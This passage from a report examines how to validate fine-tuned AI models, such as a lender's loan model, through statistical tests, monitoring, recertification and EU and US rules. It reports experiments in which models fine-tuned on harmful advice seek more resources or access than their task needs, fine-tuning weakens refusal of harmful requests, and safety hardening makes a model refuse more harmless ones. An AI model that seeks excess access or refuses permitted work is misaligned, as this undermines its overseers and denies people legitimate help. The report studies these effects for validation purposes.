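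*BRIDGE* divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them, judges it on the third, and then repeats the process with the parts rotated. It accepts an update only if a lower limit on the gain exceeds a set minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7% in every collection. A small client can use this approach without setting aside a large part of its data for a single test.

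The risk of passing a bad update also grows with the number of updates tested. If a lender tests ten bad updates separately at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Balachandran instead divides a single 5% error allowance among all future updates, giving the k-th update a share proportional to 1/k². The first test gets 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the tenth test needs about 2.7 times as many cases as a single test at 95% confidence to achieve the same accuracy margin.

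Even without any false passes, if each update may lose 1 point of accuracy, ten updates may lose 10. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline bio-creep, and it occurred regularly in simulations of approval rules that did not control errors. To prevent it, the lender can compare every update with both the version it first approved and the latest one.

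### Testing many properties

The lender doesn't need to correct for the number of properties if it releases the model only when every property passes its own non-inferiority test at the 5% level. To be released, a model with an unacceptable loss in one property would have to pass that property's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good model also has to pass every test, so testing more properties requires more data.

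If the lender tests 20 properties for any sign of change, each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each property at the 0.25% level limits this chance to 5% but doubles the number of cases needed for the same one-sided margin. The lender needs the same correction to publish 20 limits that are all true with 95% confidence.

A fixed list can also leave out the property that fine-tuning damaged. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for such damage. A language model reads some of the old and new models' answers and suggests differences between them. A blinded test then checks each suggestion on answers not used to produce it, with a correction that aims to keep the share of false discoveries to 5%. The client can use the confirmed differences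 to decide what else to test.

### Settings and missing answers

A non-inferiority result applies only to the settings the client tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. He then asked it questions that tested whether it would seek more resources or access than its task required. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, and the statistical limits ruled out a change of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. A client that turns off reasoning to save money therefore needs to test the model that way too.

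Before looking for changes, Kaplan asked each model every question twice to measure how much its results varied by chance. He then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. In representative comparisons, this was roughly 3 to 11 points for a set of 30 questions about self-interest, each asked in six wordings, and 11 to 23 points for a set of 35 harmful requests. A lender using those 35 requests could easily miss a 10-point fall in refusals.

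Tests should count missing and irrelevant answers separately. The original Qwen model almost never ran out of space before answering, but the version trained on correct medical advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. If the lender drops these cases or repeats the question until it gets an answer, the model's safety score may look normal even though customers are not getting replies.

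Answers that misunderstand the question can distort the score too. Kaplan's scoring program assigned them to one of its usual categories, and three borderline results disappeared when he excluded those answers. The lender should read a sample of the answers itself and count those that are empty, irrelevant or incoherent before interpreting any other score.

### Monitoring and when to recertify

Tests before release cannot cover later changes in the applicant population. The lender can immediately monitor the mix of applicants, each group's approval rate, the number of failed answers, and how often the new model disagrees with the old one, but repayment data arrive much later. A change in one of the early measures doesn't prove that the model has become worse, but it can help the lender decide what to investigate.

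If monthly tests at the 5% level are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, so a sequential test is more suitable. But most sequential tests assume a stable population. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of change, intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% missed the value they were tracking 15.6% of the time. Restarting them on recent data reduced this to 6.5%. With gradual change, restarting reduced the error rate from 6.3% to 0.01%.

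Some events require new tests even if the monitoring shows nothing unusual.

| Event | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| Any new weights, including an update from the provider | Go through the whole testing sequence |
| A new cut-off for approval | Recompute robustness and test accuracy and fairness again |
| A new task or set of possible answers | Define the properties again and test them |
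| A new region, loan product or type of applicant | Repeat the tests and calibration on the new population |
| A new number format, serving program or processor | Rerun the stored test cases and investigate any changed decisions |
| A new reasoning setting or standing instruction | Test behaviour again with that setting |
| A monitoring alarm or serious complaint | Test the affected property on fresh cases |

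Zhang and Chu recommend reopening the audit and rescoring the same records when software or hardware changes. Reusing old cases is reasonable here because the rescoring checks whether the same weights still make the same decisions, but a model with new weights still needs to be tested on fresh cases.

### Full recertification or proportionate testing

Repeating every test after every change is the safest policy, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In Balachandran's experiments, storing weights with 8 or 4 bits made almost no difference to accuracy. Halving the rank of the last layer's weights, which an engineer might also consider a harmless way to reduce computation, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points. In an exploratory comparison, Kaplan found that even training on correct medical advice lowered Llama 3.1's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points.

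The main argument against this policy is the time it takes. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) notes that a comprehensive audit in a regulated setting can take several months. A lender that fine-tunes every month would have replaced its model before the audit was finished. Delays can also keep a faulty model in use while the repaired version waits for approval.

Even a limited assessment can be difficult. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a system that recognises emotions in faces for an interactive film in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. On their first attempt, they had too little information about the people in the images to test fairness. After obtaining better data and improving the model, they completed the assessment for reliability and fairness, but they did not have time to examine other areas that also carried medium risk.

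An auditor can reduce the work by auditing several possible updates together. In Ajarra and Basu's framework, the client tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for those with the same parity gap as the current model. Ajarra and Basu prove that an auditor with enough data can identify all such models in any finite class, but not in some classes of unlimited flexibility. The result applies only to the population the auditor sampled, so it would not cover a lender that later expanded to a new region.

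The lender can reasonably scale its testing to the size of an update if it judges size by measured effects rather than by the number of weights changed. After every update, it should account for every property it still claims, but some will take little work. Suppose the lender has shown that an update changes at most 0.2% of decisions in each group of its current applicants. Then accuracy has fallen by at most 0.2 points, and the parity gap has grown by at most 0.4 points. If those losses are acceptable and the old limits on accuracy and the parity gap were valid for the same applicants, the lender doesn't need another large test of either property. It still has to recompute the robustness certificates, because a certified radius can shrink even if no decision changes.

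## Who is responsible for validating the adapted model?

Neither the provider nor the lender can easily run all of these tests alone. The provider has the test suite, the original data and experience of how the model fails. The lender has the new weights and the new applicants, and knows how it will use the decisions. Both have reasons not to share what they have. Test cases lose their value once clients have trained on them, and the lender's records describe real borrowers.

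If the fine-tuned model goes wrong, it may not be clear from its behaviour who caused the problem. Hopkins and colleagues compare the contributions to an AI model to the ingredients of a blended soup, because different combinations of original models and later changes can produce the same behaviour. A parity gap in the lender's model could come from the provider's encoder, the lender's past loans or both. Hopkins and colleagues also warn that earlier stages may be linked in ways the client does not know about. For instance, the lender might test its model on a public loan dataset that the provider had already used for training. The score would be too high, and the lender could find out why only if the provider disclosed its training data.

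EU law and US rules for medical devices both assign responsibility partly according to whether somebody planned the change in advance.

### When a client takes on the provider's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The assessment checks the system against requirements for data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among others.

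A client takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the assessment covered. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment.

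Suppose the provider's assessment did not mention fine-tuning, and the lender uses LoRA to adapt the model to young applicants. If this changes the model's accuracy for different age groups, the lender has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider of a new system. The lender would then assess that system itself, as the Act allows for providers of credit-scoring systems. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, it would not have to repeat tests of anything the modification left unaffected. But fine-tuning can shrink a certified radius or widen a parity gap without lowering accuracy, so the lender would need evidence that a property was unaffected before skipping its test.

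If the modification is not substantial, the original provider remains responsible for the system's conformity. The lender still has the lighter duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions for use and monitoring the system.

In many ordinary cases, it is unclear whether a modification is substantial. Schnurr discusses a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer uses the system for all its job openings, retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. A lender could easily see all of these last four changes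 in a year.

In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on this point. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as EU guidance on medical software already does. He warns against a definition so broad that companies avoid improving their systems, but he also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Such checks could catch bio-creep, the gradual decline over many updates, but would also mean more paperwork.

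The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

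### What the original provider has to supply

When a client becomes the provider of a modified system, the original provider is no longer that system's provider but must still help the client. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists what this help includes where relevant: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The list does not mention the original provider's test cases or data, so a lender might receive a description of the test suite but not the suite itself.

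The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that clients must not change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is more relevant to a general chatbot than to a loan model, which is high-risk from the start.

Schnurr finds no direct duty on clients to tell the original provider that they have modified a system. A provider that discovers a flaw in its encoder may therefore not know which clients have built on that encoder.

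To test for fairness, the lender may also need data that EU law normally restricts. For example, it has to know applicants' ethnicity to measure a parity gap between ethnic groups. The Omnibus added an exception that lets both providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must also keep the data from other parties, so a lender that relies on this exception can't send the records to the provider for testing, although it could run the provider's tests on its own computers.

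### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

The general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment, and it does not limit these to changes made by the provider. A provider could therefore try to cover fine-tuning by clients, for example by describing a certified region of weights and the tests that each adapted model must pass. It is not yet clear whether authorities would accept this. Schnurr points out that the provider can choose between a broad initial assessment, which requires more work from the provider, and a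 narrow one, which leaves clients to carry out new assessments later.

Even a planned change to one model can cause problems in other systems that depend on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the second uses that estimate to advise on the anaesthetic dose. The third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, with looser limits for low-risk patients, and the fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate. But the second and third systems may now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them. The alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it and no vendor has made a substantial modification.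 Only the hospital can test the whole chain.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer intends to make
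- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

For example, the maker of software that detects pneumonia in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify how to collect the images and how well the retrained version must perform on fresh ones. If that version missed the pass mark, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker also can't use the plan to add a new intended use, such as detecting lung cancer.

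The plan authorises changes by the manufacturer. It can include local adaptation, in which the device receives different updates at different hospitals, but the manufacturer must specify in advance how this will work and remains responsible for it. A hospital that fine-tunes the software on its own initiative is acting outside the plan. If it significantly changes the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, it may count as a remanufacturer with its own regulatory duties. It is less certain how far this applies to a hospital that adapts a model only for its own patients.

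### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model that the lender fine-tunes to answer customers' questions. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules treat a client as the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

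Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Full fine-tuning therefore reaches the threshold only if it uses about a third as much data as the original training. If the provider trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the lender would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion, which is 500,000 times as much data as a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens. If a client can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

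The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The compute threshold is a poor guide to whether a model needs new safety tests. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argue more generally in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that rules based on training computation may not reliably capture risk. The experiments on fine-tuned language models support their argument, since training runs far below the threshold made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

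A client that does cross the threshold usually has to document only its modification and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the client takes on all the duties for such models. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The purpose of a system can matter more than the amount of computation. If the lender builds a tool that prompts the same language model to rank loan applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. Schnurr describes an equivalent tool for job applications. He considers the case less clear when staff gradually start using a general-purpose assistant to summarise and compare candidates, because nobody has decided to give the assistant a new purpose.

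### What certification schemes do about later changes

Voluntary schemes have not settled what should happen to a certificate when the model changes. Anisetti and colleagues want certification to guide changes as well as track them, so that each new version keeps its certified properties. They would store the evidence in the certificate so that a later assessor could reproduce the tests. They would also allow separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the model. If the lender compressed its model without retraining it, for example, the first two certificates could stay in place while an assessor tested the compressed version. But Anisetti and colleagues don't work out the rules for renewing a certificate after a change.

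A change of use may require a new fairness certificate even if the model stays the same. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed 14 experts, 12 of them from industry, for *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*. Nine described fairness as dependent on the use case, and two said that it changes over time. Because the interviews were open-ended, experts who did not raise these points did not necessarily disagree with them. On this view, a certificate should name the use it covers, and a client that adapts a certified recruitment model for lending should not expect to keep the certificate.

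Three of the experts suggested certifying individuals instead of processes. Such a certificate would remain valid after any amount of fine-tuning, but, like a certificate for a company's management system, it would give no direct assurance about the adapted model.

Autischer and colleagues used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess the system that recognises emotions in faces. The catalogue covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. They chose to assess fairness and reliability, and after improving the model they repeated the full assessment in both areas, not just the points that had failed.

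The improved model passed, although it was right for only 45.6% of people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% of younger people. Autischer and colleagues accepted this because they could not find more training data for older people, who were not the main audience for the art installation that used the system. They said other uses would require a solution before certification, so a client that adapted the model for a care home could not rely on the pass.

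Passing also did not establish compliance with the AI Act. Harmonised standards are official European standards that allow a provider to presume that its system complies. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not one of them, and the full set was not yet available. Autischer and colleagues had to rebuild the original model before they could improve it, because its developers no longer maintained it. A client that expects years of help from its provider may face the same problem.

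### Provider, client or both by contract

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four roles: the provider of the original model, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the deployer. A lender that adapts a model, builds it into its own software and uses it fills the last three roles.

Making the provider responsible makes most sense when it fine-tunes the model on its own servers and the client never receives the weights. The European Commission's guidelines support this, because control of the weights can help determine whether the provider or the client has modified a general-purpose model. The provider can run its whole test suite on each new version without revealing the test cases, and can refuse to serve a version that fails. It can also prepare a model for fine-tuning in ways the client cannot, such as pre-training it on a mix of clean and noisy images.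 A legal duty would give it more reason to do so. But the provider can't measure accuracy on the lender's applicants without their records, and it can't test a downloaded model unless the client gives it access. If providers had to answer for every adaptation, some might stop releasing weights.

The main argument for making the client responsible is that the client decides how to change the model and where to use it. New evidence on accuracy, parity gaps and coverage also has to come from the client's own applicants. If the client downloaded the model, it may be the only party that knows the new version exists.

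Industry guidance supports a similar view. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes it as a taxonomy of the risks companies take on when they deploy such models, with evaluations to measure them. Scale AI notes that a model on a closed network has no provider filter between it and its users, so the model itself has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

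Scale AI's experiments suggest that correcting a model can cost much less than testing it properly. The company trained an NVIDIA model to decline requests to profile people by traits such as national origin or religion, a particular concern in hiring, lending and insurance. The model went from declining 8% of these requests to declining 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of matching lawful requests. The training cost about $186, but Scale AI had to build the test itself, and the model still failed to decline about four in ten profiling requests. When the company trained another model to resist dangerous requests, that model's refusal rate for harmless ones rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, which a client testing only dangerous requests would have missed.

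Few small lenders have this expertise. Four of Freiberger and Buchmann's experts said that certification should not disadvantage small companies. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documentation, but a small lender still needs as many test cases as a large one for the same margin of error. The lender may also be tempted to accept weak evidence for a model it has already paid to adapt.

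A contract can assign each task to the party better placed to do it. The table gives one possible division for a lender that has downloaded and fine-tuned the loan model.

| Task | Who does it | What the other party supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the robustness of the new weights | Lender | The provider's verification tool and settings |
| Measure accuracy, parity gaps and coverage | Lender, on its own applicants | The provider's test methods and known weaknesses |
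| Check that old abilities survive | Provider, on test cases that it keeps secret | Access to the lender's new model |
| Investigate failures | Both | The lender's incident reports and the provider's knowledge of the original training |
| Give notice of changes | Each for its own changes | A named contact and time to retest |

Some proofs already divide this way. For certificates of individual fairness, the provider certifies the encoder and the client certifies the head. A lender that wants to keep its weights secret from the provider can use zero-knowledge proofs for its share.

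Shared responsibility can also leave a gap if each party assumes the other has run a test. The best arrangement is therefore to make the client responsible for the version it deploys and require the provider to supply what only the provider has. The AI Act comes close to this for substantial modifications of high-risk systems. If the provider controls the weights, or makes planned updates to a medical device, it should be responsible for the new version, and the client should check how that version performs in its own setting.

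A contract cannot change every legal duty. The AI Act expressly allows the parties to allocate obligations differently when a client only puts its name on a high-risk system, but does not expressly allow this for substantial modifications. The lender could pay the original provider to carry out the tests, but would still legally be the provider of the modified system. The lender may also lack the bargaining power to get the help it needs, especially if changing supplier would mean starting again with another model.

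Open-weight models are the hardest case for contracts, because a client can download one without contacting the provider. The Omnibus requires suppliers of AI models used in high-risk systems to specify the necessary information and assistance in a written agreement. It exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. The provider of a popular model could hardly negotiate with thousands of clients. Schnurr also finds it unclear whether a provider that has forbidden high-risk uses still owes this assistance. Until that is settled, a lender that builds on such a model has to plan to validate it using published documentation and its own tests.
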